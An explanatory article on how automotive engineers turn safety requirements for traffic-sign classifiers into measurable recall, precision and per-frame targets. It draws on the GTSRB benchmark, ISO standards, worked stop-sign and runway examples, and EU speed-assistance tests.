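# Turning safety requirements for a traffic-sign classifier into measurable targets

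## What a traffic-sign classifier does and how it can cause harm

Traffic-sign recognition systems find road signs in camera images and work out what each one means. Driver-assistance systems use this to display the current speed limit. Automated driving functions use it to choose a speed, stop at a junction or give control back to the driver. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues reported in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) that such systems were already on sale in high- and mid-range cars, though they often covered only some signs. The component that names the sign is a classifier, today usually a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled example images.

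To show that a traffic-sign classifier is safe, engineers start from a safety requirement, which states what a system must do or avoid to keep risk acceptable. One example is "Do not miss construction signs." No test can show whether a classifier meets this requirement, because it doesn't specify the distance, the weather or how many misses are tolerable, and any trained network will miss some signs. To put figures on it, engineers need some knowledge of how the classifier fits into the car's overall system and how its errors affect later stages.

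### From camera frame to driving decision

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British Standards Institution, describes a typical processing chain. A camera delivers a stream of frames, and a pre-processing step evens out the light level, removes sensor noise and resizes each image. This step can also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, or that shows damage to the camera, and a rejection may put the vehicle into a safe state. A detector then searches the frame and returns a bounding box for each object, which is a rectangle whose corners are fixed by four numbers. The classifier assigns the contents of each box a label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "construction".

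Detection means drawing a box around a sign, and classification means naming the sign inside it. Some networks do both in one pass, including the YOLO ("you only look once") model in Hawkins's example, but it is useful to measure the two kinds of error separately. A sign the detector misses never reaches the classifier, so testing the classifier alone won't reveal the error. For example, using invented numbers, if a detector finds 95% of construction signs and a classifier labels 98% of those correctly, the system gets about 93% right in any one frame. Public benchmarks also separate the tasks. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013) has 900 images for detection alone.

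Along with the label comes a confidence. The network computes a raw score z for every sign on its list, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one:

confidence in class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose an image gets a score of 4 for "construction", 2 for "general danger" and 1 for "traffic lights", and that these are the only classes. The exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the confidences must add up to one, an advertising board inside a bounding box also receives a sign label, unless the classes include "no sign". Labels with a confidence of 0.84 may not be right 84% of the time, and the difference between confidence and accuracy is called calibration error.

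The labels then go into an object database, which combines them with data from other channels and tracks each object over time. A decision component acts on the contents of that database. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames as the car passes, this component has several chances to register the sign and can wait for more evidence before acting. In the recordings behind the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of about 52,000 sign images in 43 classes, the camera ran at 25 frames per second and captured each sign in roughly 5 to 250 images, or 0.2 to 10 seconds of footage.

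A single misclassified frame seldom does damage, but a run of them can, and these errors tend to come in runs because they share a cause. Stallkamp and colleagues found that one physical sign, a yellow diamond marking a priority road, accounted for more than 15% of the errors made by the best network in their comparison. In about half of the sign's images, overexposure had washed out most of the yellow. Waiting for a few more frames does not help much if the light stays the same.

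Hawkins lists three errors that a wrong output can cause in the sign database: it lacks a sign that exists, contains one that does not, or puts one in the wrong place. If a stop sign is missing, the car may not stop. If the database contains a stop sign that does not exist, the car brakes for no visible reason, risking a rear-end collision. If a sign is in the wrong place, the car might obey one meant only for traffic leaving the motorway and brake abruptly on the main carriageway.

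### The highway pilot

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give an example in which the first kind of error matters most. A highway pilot system drives the car autonomously on the highway under certain conditions and adjusts its driving to roadside signs. When the car approaches a construction sign, the system must switch off and return control to the driver. If the classifier labels that sign as some other warning in nearly every frame, the system stays on, and the driver may get no prompt before the lanes narrow or shift.

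Another part of the car, such as a map, may still reveal the construction site. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used method for building safety cases around trained models. It allows engineers to demand less of the classifier where such redundancy exists. Engineers using it should also consider the human as a fallback, along with people's tendency to over-trust automation. For the highway pilot, the driver is a weak fallback when the classifier misses the sign, because the driver's cue to take over depends on the classifier recognizing it.

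### Counting hits and misses

A confusion matrix is a table that sets the true class of each test image against the class that the classifier reported. For 43 kinds of sign it has 43 rows and 43 columns. For a question about one kind of sign it shrinks to four cells. Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, on GTSRB and reported these counts for construction signs in the test set:

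| | Classifier reports "construction" | Classifier reports another sign |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a construction sign | 470 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Image shows another sign | 10 false positives (FP) | 12,149 true negatives (TN) |

Recall is the share of real signs of a given type that the classifier labels correctly, TP / (TP + FN). For construction signs it is 470 / 480, or 97.9%, so the network missed one construction image in 48. Precision is the share of the classifier's reports of a sign type that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). It is also 470 / 480, although Herd and Burton give it as 97%. Their four counts add up to 12,639, nine more than the number of images in the test set. The error is probably in the true negatives, which neither formula uses.

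Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide for this purpose. On the construction question, accuracy is 99.8%. A classifier that never reported a construction sign would have zero recall but still score 96.2% for accuracy, because 96.2% of the images show something else. Herd and Burton therefore single out recall as the crucial figure for the highway pilot, and they call 98% a good value but "certainly not sufficient".

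Raising recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. If the pilot hands over only when the confidence for "construction" reaches 0.9, the image with a confidence of 0.84 counts as a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 catches it, but will probably also cause handovers for some signs unrelated to roadworks.

### Why "recognise signs correctly" is not a specification

In ordinary software, a programmer can write a rule that warns the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit, and a reviewer can check the code against the requirement. But nobody can write a rule specifying which arrangements of pixels make up a construction sign at every distance, in every light and under every layer of dirt, so developers collect examples and use training to find the network's weights. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the network reproduces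 a relation between inputs and outputs that nobody has stated, so its behaviour is no longer evident from the design, and methods of analysis that rely on a readable model do not carry over directly. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the behaviour, so earlier proofs or tests no longer establish how the new version behaves.

The AMLAS guidance calls the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap". Developers often treat the training data as the requirement, meaning the network should do whatever the examples show. This is convenient for common signs in good light but much less so for rare events, which have few examples and pose most of the danger.

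Errors also remain after any amount of training, and this changes the logical form of the requirement. Herd and Burton start from a contract of the usual kind: for every input that satisfies the assumptions about road and weather, the output satisfies the guarantee. A single missed sign breaks it. They replace it with a statement about probability,

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion,

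where each input counts according to how often it occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the function is meant to work. Nobody can observe that probability directly. Developers measure a stand-in, such as recall on a finite set of test images, and then have to argue that the stand-in lies close to the real thing.

Even an agreed error rate would not show how much harm each error does. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues point out that labelling a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than labelling it as 70 mph. The ten false negatives and ten false positives in the table affect accuracy equally, but their consequences differ. A false positive causes a needless handover, which carries some risk, while a false negative can leave the pilot driving into roadworks. The AMLAS guidance therefore warns against relying on a single measure, and also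 against pursuing safety until the function is useless. A pilot that handed over at every triangular sign would miss very few construction sites, but it would hand over needlessly so often that few people would want it.

### The benchmark behind the numbers

The counts above come from GTSRB, which much other published work on sign classification also uses. Stallkamp and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded with one type of camera on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, then reduced these to a final set of 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes. Each image shows one sign with a narrow margin around it, so the task is only to classify the sign.

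The images come in tracks. A track is a series of 30 pictures of one physical sign, taken as the car drove past, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page confirms that each real sign occurs only once in the set. The 480 construction images in the test set therefore show just 16 signs, which limits how much a test on them can prove. Stallkamp and colleagues kept 50% of the data for basic training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing, and they assigned whole tracks to one part or another. Had they shuffled single images, near-copies of the training pictures would have turned up in the test. Developers now usually merge the first two parts, which gives *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) its split of 39,209 training and 12,630 test images. (Herd and Burton give 51,840 as the size of their training set, but that is the whole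 benchmark.)

When thinning the data, Stallkamp and colleagues dropped every track with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine tracks. As a side effect, the benchmark lacks signs that the camera caught only briefly, as well as the rarest kinds of sign. This matters for the highway pilot because a car at 120 km/h covers 40 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes to record 30 frames.

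As a human baseline, 32 people each classified about 400 test images at a time and averaged 98.84% correct. In a separate trial of eight people, the best performer classified the entire test set and got 99.22% right. The best machine entry, a committee of convolutional networks, reached 99.46%. It did worst on the triangular danger signs, which include the German construction sign, with 99.07% correct. It mostly confused signs within the same group, getting the shape right but the pictogram wrong. The scoring counted all mistakes equally.

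Accuracy has since come close to 100%. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.9% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and describes the benchmark as saturated. Part of the last few tenths of a percentage point may come from fifteen years of tuning on the same public images. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that, as early as the contest's first round, some teams submitted so many variants that they were in effect fitting their methods to the test set, and the organisers had to impose a limit.

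The same ConvNeXt is much less accurate on other datasets. It scores 87% to 89% on computer-generated German signs from Sielemann and colleagues, and 77% on CATERED, another synthetic set. Some of that drop must come from the artificial look of the images, since a network trained on CATERED reaches only 86% there. Real photographs give a cleaner comparison. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, trained 19 models on signs from around the world but excluded GTSRB and every other German image. These models scored between 90% and 95% on GTSRB, so familiarity with German signs and the GTSRB footage seems to add at least five percentage points. On the paper's own test set of 454 sign classes, the best model in the main comparison scored 95.3% overall and 93.1% on crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Crops are small when a sign is still far away, which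 is when classifying it would help the highway pilot most.

### Three standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different ways a traffic-sign classifier can become dangerous. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults, which include random hardware failures and systematic mistakes in the design of hardware or software. One example is a memory error that corrupts the classifier's weights. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It applies when nothing has broken but the function is still not good enough for the situation, such as when the classifier misses a sign against a low sun.

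ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which can precede a full standard. A month earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had judged that automotive AI standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering data and the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both. According to Hawkins's summary, developers must trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement, attach pass/fail criteria to every test case, and report any part of the input space where the system falls short. The specification refers developers to ISO 26262 for hardware faults and conventional design faults.

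In Hawkins's example, engineers first analyze the whole vehicle under the two older standards to derive the safety requirements they allocate to the machine-learning component. The requirement for stop signs starts as a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles of driving. Developers then use ISO/PAS 8800 to refine the requirements into properties they can measure on the trained model.

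## From a vehicle hazard to a number for the classifier

To turn a vehicle hazard into a number for the classifier, engineers decide how much harm the vehicle may cause, work out how many missed signs that allows, spread those misses over the signs the car will meet, and calculate how reliable the classifier must be on each camera frame. Hawkins follows these steps in order for stop signs. The worked example gives the final requirements but not the intermediate figures, such as the permissible number of misses or the number of signs, so an illustration has to use invented values for them.

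### From harm to misses per sign

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, a pilot for motorway traffic jams. For hazards that arise in short episodes, they use a simple product:

injuries per hour = episodes per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision, if it fails) × P(injury, if they collide)

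In one of their examples, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours, a failure to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the budget for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1), or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. (Werling and colleagues chose their values for clarity, not realism.)

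The division is mechanical once the budget has been chosen. Werling and colleagues require the system to injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do, by some safety factor, and then give each hazard a share of the permitted total. They expect to move shares between hazards during development as they learn what the system can do.

For a stop sign, the episode is the car's approach to it. Suppose the hazard analysis allows one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles, and the car meets 200 stop signs over that distance. The tolerable probability of missing each sign is then 1/200, or 0.005. On a suburban route with 1,000 stop signs over the same distance, it would be only 0.001. The figure therefore depends on the roads in the operational design domain.

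One miss per 1,000 miles is probably too lenient a target for a car with no other safeguard. At an average of 30 mph, it allows 0.03 misses per hour. If one miss in 1,000 ends in a collision and one such collision in 100 causes a severe injury, the misses cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, twice the rate that Werling and colleagues assume for human drivers in their traffic-jam example. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a real target would have to be stricter, or that something else, such as a map, would have to catch most of the misses.

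According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for developers of highly automated systems to break a vehicle-level risk criterion down into component performance but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 treats this breakdown as already done. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a consistent terminology for it in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a model of collision severity to limit errors in an object's estimated state, such as its position, and a Bayesian model to limit errors about whether the object exists. They then divide the requirement among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution.

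### Frames before the braking point

A car has to register a stop sign while it can still stop comfortably. Hawkins bases the required distance on the highest speed the car may be travelling and its worst braking performance in adverse road conditions. The frame rate and the decision component then determine how many frames the classifier must get right for each sign.

A car travelling at 50 mph (22.4 metres per second) and braking at a comfortable 3.5 m/s² needs v²/2a, or about 71 metres, to stop. If the classifier can first read the sign at 80 metres, the car covers the remaining 9 metres in 0.4 seconds, and a camera running at 25 frames per second captures about ten frames. At 30 mph the same car needs only 26 metres to stop, which leaves time for about 100 frames. At 53 mph it needs the full 80 metres, which leaves no time to capture any. On a slippery road where the car can brake at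 only 3 m/s², it cannot stop within 80 metres even from 50 mph. The requirement therefore has to be based on the fastest approach on the worst surface, and lowering the speed limit for the automated function can improve safety more than a better classifier.

The decision component also needs a rule for combining frames. Suppose it accepts a stop sign once the classifier has detected the sign in six of the ten frames. Requiring more frames would protect against phantom signs but make real ones easier to miss.

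### The three stop-sign requirements

From an analysis of these factors, Hawkins derives three requirements:

- **Missed signs.** The component must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
- **False detections.** Where no stop sign exists on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
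- **Position.** The system must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 95% covers the whole machine-learning component, which finds the sign and names it. If the detector finds the sign in 97% of frames, the classifier must name it correctly in 0.95 / 0.97, or 97.9%, of the frames it receives. Herd and Burton's network achieved almost exactly that recall for construction signs.

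The first requirement also gives every frame within 80 metres the same weight. At a steady 50 mph, a car takes 3.6 seconds to cover that distance and captures about 89 frames, but only the first ten arrive before the braking point. A component that meets the 95% target may miss four or five of the 89. Distant signs are smaller and harder to read, so many of those misses could fall in the first ten frames. If they all did, recall in those frames would be about 55%, and the six-of-ten rule would confirm only about half of the signs in time. A separate recall target for the distances before the braking point would be safer.

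The wording on false detections can be read in two ways. The 99% may be a confidence threshold, so that the component must never report a non-existent stop sign with a confidence above 0.99 but could report any number of them at 0.98. Or it may be a success rate, so that in more than 99% of the frames without a stop sign the component must report none. The second reading better fits the words "per frame" and the requirement's purpose of preventing needless braking. Engineers need the confidence of every false report to test the first reading, but only need to count frames to test the second.

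A 99% success rate is modest for a camera running at 25 frames per second. The camera produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a 1% error rate allows up to 900 false detections in an hour of driving without stop signs. If these errors were independent, six would fall within the same ten frames less than once in 50,000 hours. If they came in runs of ten consecutive frames, because an advertising board looks like a stop sign from every angle, the car would brake for a nonexistent sign 90 times an hour. Hawkins notes that a system may also use its GPS location to judge how likely a stop sign is, which would filter out some of these false detections.

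The position requirement specifies no rate, so under a literal reading, a single frame that places a sign 1.3 metres from its true position violates it. In the next stage of the example, Hawkins combines all three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

### Dependence between frames

Is 95% per frame enough to keep misses below 0.005 per sign? With the six-of-ten rule, the car misses a sign when at least five of the ten frames are wrong. If errors in different frames are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability:

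P(miss) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k frames are wrong. The sum is 0.00006, or about 6 missed signs in 100,000. If the frames are instead fully dependent, the classifier gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. Extra frames then don't help, and the car misses 5 signs in 100.

| Frame errors | Misses per sign | Misses per 1,000 miles (200 signs) |
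|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| Tolerable limit | 0.005 | 1 |
| Fully dependent | 0.05 | 10 |

With 95% recall per frame, the miss rate per sign is about 80 times lower than the target if frames are independent, but 10 times higher if they are fully dependent. The requirement doesn't specify which to assume. To keep misses at 0.005 per sign, the component needs a per-frame recall of about 87% if frames are independent and 99.5% if they are fully dependent.

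Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes, and a fairly small amount of dependence is enough to reach the tolerable limit. Suppose the classifier gets a few signs wrong in every frame, perhaps because they are faded, and makes independent errors on all the others. The car reaches the limit if those few make up just under one sign in 200, even though they account for only about a tenth of all frame errors. The overexposed priority-road sign in the German benchmark caused a similar cluster of errors.

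A confusion matrix that counts images can't show how much errors cluster. Herd and Burton's ten false negatives could be one frame from each of ten construction signs, in which case the six-of-ten rule would still detect every sign, or ten consecutive frames of one sign, in which case the rule would miss it. To distinguish these cases, developers have to group the test images by physical sign and count the signs that the full decision rule misses.

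Another option is to combine sources whose errors have different causes. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If the sensors' errors are independent, the estimated failure probability of the vote is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Independence is easier to defend between different types of sensor than between successive frames from one camera, but it isn't guaranteed. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background.

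### Runway signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a very similar problem in aviation, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Pai starts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and derives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per taxi operation.

The timing is similar to that of the stop sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s². Detection must begin at 85 metres, and the aircraft travels 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. The remaining 19 metres take about 1.2 seconds, during which the network processes twelve images. The system confirms a sign when the network detects one in at least six of them.

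Assuming independent images, Pai finds that the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and rounds this down to 10% to leave a margin. The requirement becomes a recall of at least 0.9 on test data. At that recall, the binomial formula gives a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, a quarter of the limit. Pai calculates that requiring five detections instead of seven roughly doubles the tolerable miss rate per image, from about 9% to about 18%. Requiring fewer detections would also make false alarms more common, but Pai leaves false alarms to future work.

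Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent but gives two arguments for assuming they are. The first is that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong, so requirements based on them meet the safety target by construction. This doesn't work for the per-image figure. If a network reads nine signs correctly in every image but misses a tenth sign in all of its images, its recall is 0.9, but it fails to warn the pilot at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

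The second argument is that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on real, correlated image sequences. This argument is much sounder, because Pai keeps the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation as a requirement alongside the per-image recall. The network that always misses the tenth sign would fail to meet that limit. Recall per image is then a design target, and the safety claim depends on how often the system misses whole signs.

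### Lane markings

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, publish more of the intermediate figures. Their system keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway, using a network that finds lane markings in camera images. They argue that the usual templates for writing requirements leave out what matters for a trained network, and propose one with these elements:

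[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criterion] [number of inputs] [probability of failure] [confidence]

In this form, the stop-sign illustration might read: "On dry roads by day, when a stop sign stands on the planned path 71 to 80 metres ahead, the number of correct frames SHALL be at least six in ten consecutive frames, with a failure probability of at most 0.005 per sign, at 95% confidence." The template forces the writer to say how many frames count together and whether the failure probability applies to a frame or a sign. Hawkins's 95% requirement does neither. (The confidence concerns how much testing stands behind the figure.)

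The lane study then proceeds from the vehicle to the network:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves its safe area | under 10⁻⁸ per hour | Risk budget based on earlier literature |
| Share allotted to perception | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | Published failure rates of components |
| Error in lateral position | over 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row | Safe drivable area, for the 0.66 m |
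| Run of frames without a detection | under 94 | Car may rely on old markings for 0.94 s |
| Accuracy, calculated | 0.973 | Assumed growth of errors from frame to frame |
| Accuracy, required | 0.889 | Judgement |
| Recall and precision, required | 0.910 and 0.995 | Search for error combinations within two limits |

The limits on distance and time have a clear physical basis, but the error rates are less well supported. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so a tolerance of 0.66 metres is plausible.

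To calculate accuracy, Shahbeigi and colleagues require that the probability of failing for 143 frames in a row stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They leave the full derivations to a later paper, including how a limit per hour becomes a limit per run of frames. An hour contains 360,000 frames at the 100 frames per second that their figures imply, so the two are not interchangeable. They do take dependence into account, by assuming that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. Their result, a per-frame error of at most 0.027, comes out if one solves

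p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

But from the 76th frame onwards, the individual factors exceed one, which is impossible for probabilities. If one caps them at one, the same equation allows a per-frame error of about 0.24, or an accuracy of only 0.76. The 0.973 figure therefore seems to come more from the formula than from the car. The growth factor of 1.05 is also an assumption, which Shahbeigi and colleagues don't support with measurements.

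They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889. They say they weighed the calculation against safeguards elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, but they give no formula. The change quadruples the permitted error, from 0.027 to 0.111, so the final figure depends more on judgement than on the earlier calculation.

To derive recall and precision, Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the error limit of 0.027 with a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames without a detection. The second limit is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which treats frames as independent, whereas the first treats them as dependent. The two limits do not determine recall and precision, because someone must still choose how to divide the permitted errors between missed markings and false ones. Allowing missed markings in 0.020 of all frames and false ones in 0.001 reproduces the published figures almost exactly. This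 split is sensible if false markings are the more dangerous error.

The final recall and precision requirements also make the accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant. Any network with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.905, however many frames contain markings. On a motorway where almost every frame shows lane markings, the same network could be wrong in up to 9.5% of frames, more than three times the calculated limit of 2.7%.

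The exercise is still useful because Shahbeigi and colleagues show each step with its figures, so others can find the weak steps, which nobody can do with Hawkins's 95%. They also recognise that an average error rate does not describe a failure that happens every time the network receives a particular input. They say that developers must eliminate such failures, and that any reproducible failure found during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the team must go back through the safety process.

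### A legal target for speed limits

EU law already sets an accuracy target for speed-limit signs. Since 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car back when it goes too fast. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the tests. The system may get the limit from a camera that reads signs, a map, or both, so the target applies to the whole system and not to a classifier alone.

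On a test drive of 400 km, the system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar roads. Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the route must be in darkness. The parties may agree to stop after 300 km if the result has settled. Manufacturers must maintain this reliability for 14 years after they build the car.

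A separate test covers individual signs. The car must display the new limit no later than 2.0 seconds after passing the sign, which at 130 km/h means within 72 metres. That would be far too late for a stop sign. If the system works by observing signs, the test signs must not be in the car's map, because the stated aim is for systems to recognise temporary signs such as those at roadworks. The testers choose at least three signs, all of which the car must get right, and the manufacturer documents compliance for the rest. Three signs are weak evidence by themselves, because a system that reads each sign correctly 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing.

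The rule's requirements also apply only to signs that conform to national standards, have no significant damage and are not even partly covered. The system must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. These conditions make the test repeatable, but they exclude many of the situations where a camera is most likely to fail.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, compared the legal measure with one of its own. As Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, explains, Thatcham checked whether each car showed the right limit at every point where the limit changed. Its testers drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for all three:

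| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars scored above the legal threshold of 90% by distance, yet the MG was wrong at about one in four speed-limit changes. A long stretch of motorway under a single limit adds many correct miles but only one decision. The BMW was wrong at 9.7% of changes but over only 1.6% of the distance, which implies that a typical error lasted about a sixth as long as a typical stretch between changes. Scoring by distance therefore hides missed signs, much as averaging over frames does.

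Thatcham tested only three cars, on British roads, so its figures do not represent the whole market, but they show how much the unit of counting matters. An engineer at Thatcham told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW's mistakes were less frequent but much larger. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 100 mph. A car could accelerate suddenly if its cruise control acted on one of these limits.

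Higher speed makes the task harder, as expected from the frame calculation. Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested a passenger car against the same EU rule in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*. The car passed, but it recognised the signs later at higher speeds.

The engineer at Thatcham suggested a minimum of 90% correct readings where the speed limit changes, which only the BMW would have met. That allows one error in ten, twenty times the one-in-200 rate in the stop-sign illustration. A driver who is still responsible for the car's speed can correct such errors, so the figure may be acceptable for speed assistance, but not for the highway pilot.

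## Breaking the requirement into testable properties

A target such as 95% of frames limits how often a component may fail, but it does not show when or why it fails. Two classifiers can have the same recall even if one misses signs at random and the other misses every sign in fog. To find such weaknesses before they cause failures on the road, engineers break the safety requirement into model properties that they can test separately.

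### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes out the safety contract in symbols:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

M(i) is the model's output for input i, A is a set of assumptions about the road and the car, and G is the guarantee. For the highway pilot, A might be that the camera works and that a construction sign stands within 80 metres with at most half of it covered. G might be that the pilot hands over to the driver in time. If the pilot fails to hand over because the sign is buried in snow, it has not broken the contract, because the contract applies only where the assumptions hold. Narrower assumptions make a contract easier to satisfy, but the car then needs some other way to detect when they no longer hold.

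Burton's probabilistic form, which tolerates some errors, is:

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of construction signs appear in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% against a low sun. If the pilot responds in time to 99%, 95% and 60% of them respectively, the weighted success rate is 98.3%. Poor performance against a low sun barely affects this rate because the condition is rare.

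Developers don't know P(i), and Burton doubts that anyone can fully characterise it for automated driving. Developers instead count test images, giving each the same weight. With equal numbers of clear, rainy and low-sun images, the same pilot would score 84.7%. With no low-sun images and the other two types in their natural proportions, it would score 98.6%. The German benchmark contains only daytime video, so any result calculated from it gives night driving a weight of zero.

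### From the guarantee to measurable properties

A test on still images cannot show whether the pilot would have handed over in time. Herd and Burton therefore replace the guarantee G with a property P that developers can measure, such as a correct label, and count how often it holds in a finite sample:

(number of test images where A and P hold) / (number of test images where A holds) ≈ probability of G, given A

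(They call both sides failure rates, although the formula counts successes.) The approximation can fail if the sample differs from conditions on the road, or if satisfying the property does not lead to the guarantee. In an earlier paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap". More images of the same kind reduce sampling error but do not help if correct labels on single images do not reliably predict timely handovers.

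One property is seldom enough, so Burton uses several. Each has its own test sample S, a measure E and a validation target VT:

E₁(S₁, M) ≥ VT₁ and … and Eₙ(Sₙ, M) ≥ VTₙ ⇒ the system meets its acceptance criterion

The arrow here stands for an inductive inference, which the evidence supports but does not prove. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) points out that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements or how to choose suitable target values. The paper uses subjective logic, which represents a judgement as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to work out how much confidence the combined evidence justifies.

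### Working back from errors to causes

Burton chooses the properties by tracing how a failure happens. A limitation in the training data or the network's design leaves a weakness in the model. A particular input, called a triggering condition, exposes that weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the error, the car may act unsafely. Engineers can follow this chain forwards from a suspected weakness or backwards from a failure found in testing.

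Burton applies the method to pedestrian detection. The main entries in the analysis are:

| Error | Weakness in the model | Cause | Remedy during development | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated softmax values | Temperature scaling | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
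| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Phantom pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Change in the operating environment | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Temperature scaling divides all of the network's raw scores by the same constant, which changes the confidences but not the label. Adversarial training adds images that someone has altered to fool the network. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the output for a given image.

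The same error can have several causes, each with its own remedy. If a network mislabels construction signs because it saw too few of them in training, temperature scaling will not help. Engineers who know only the error rate cannot tell which remedy to use.

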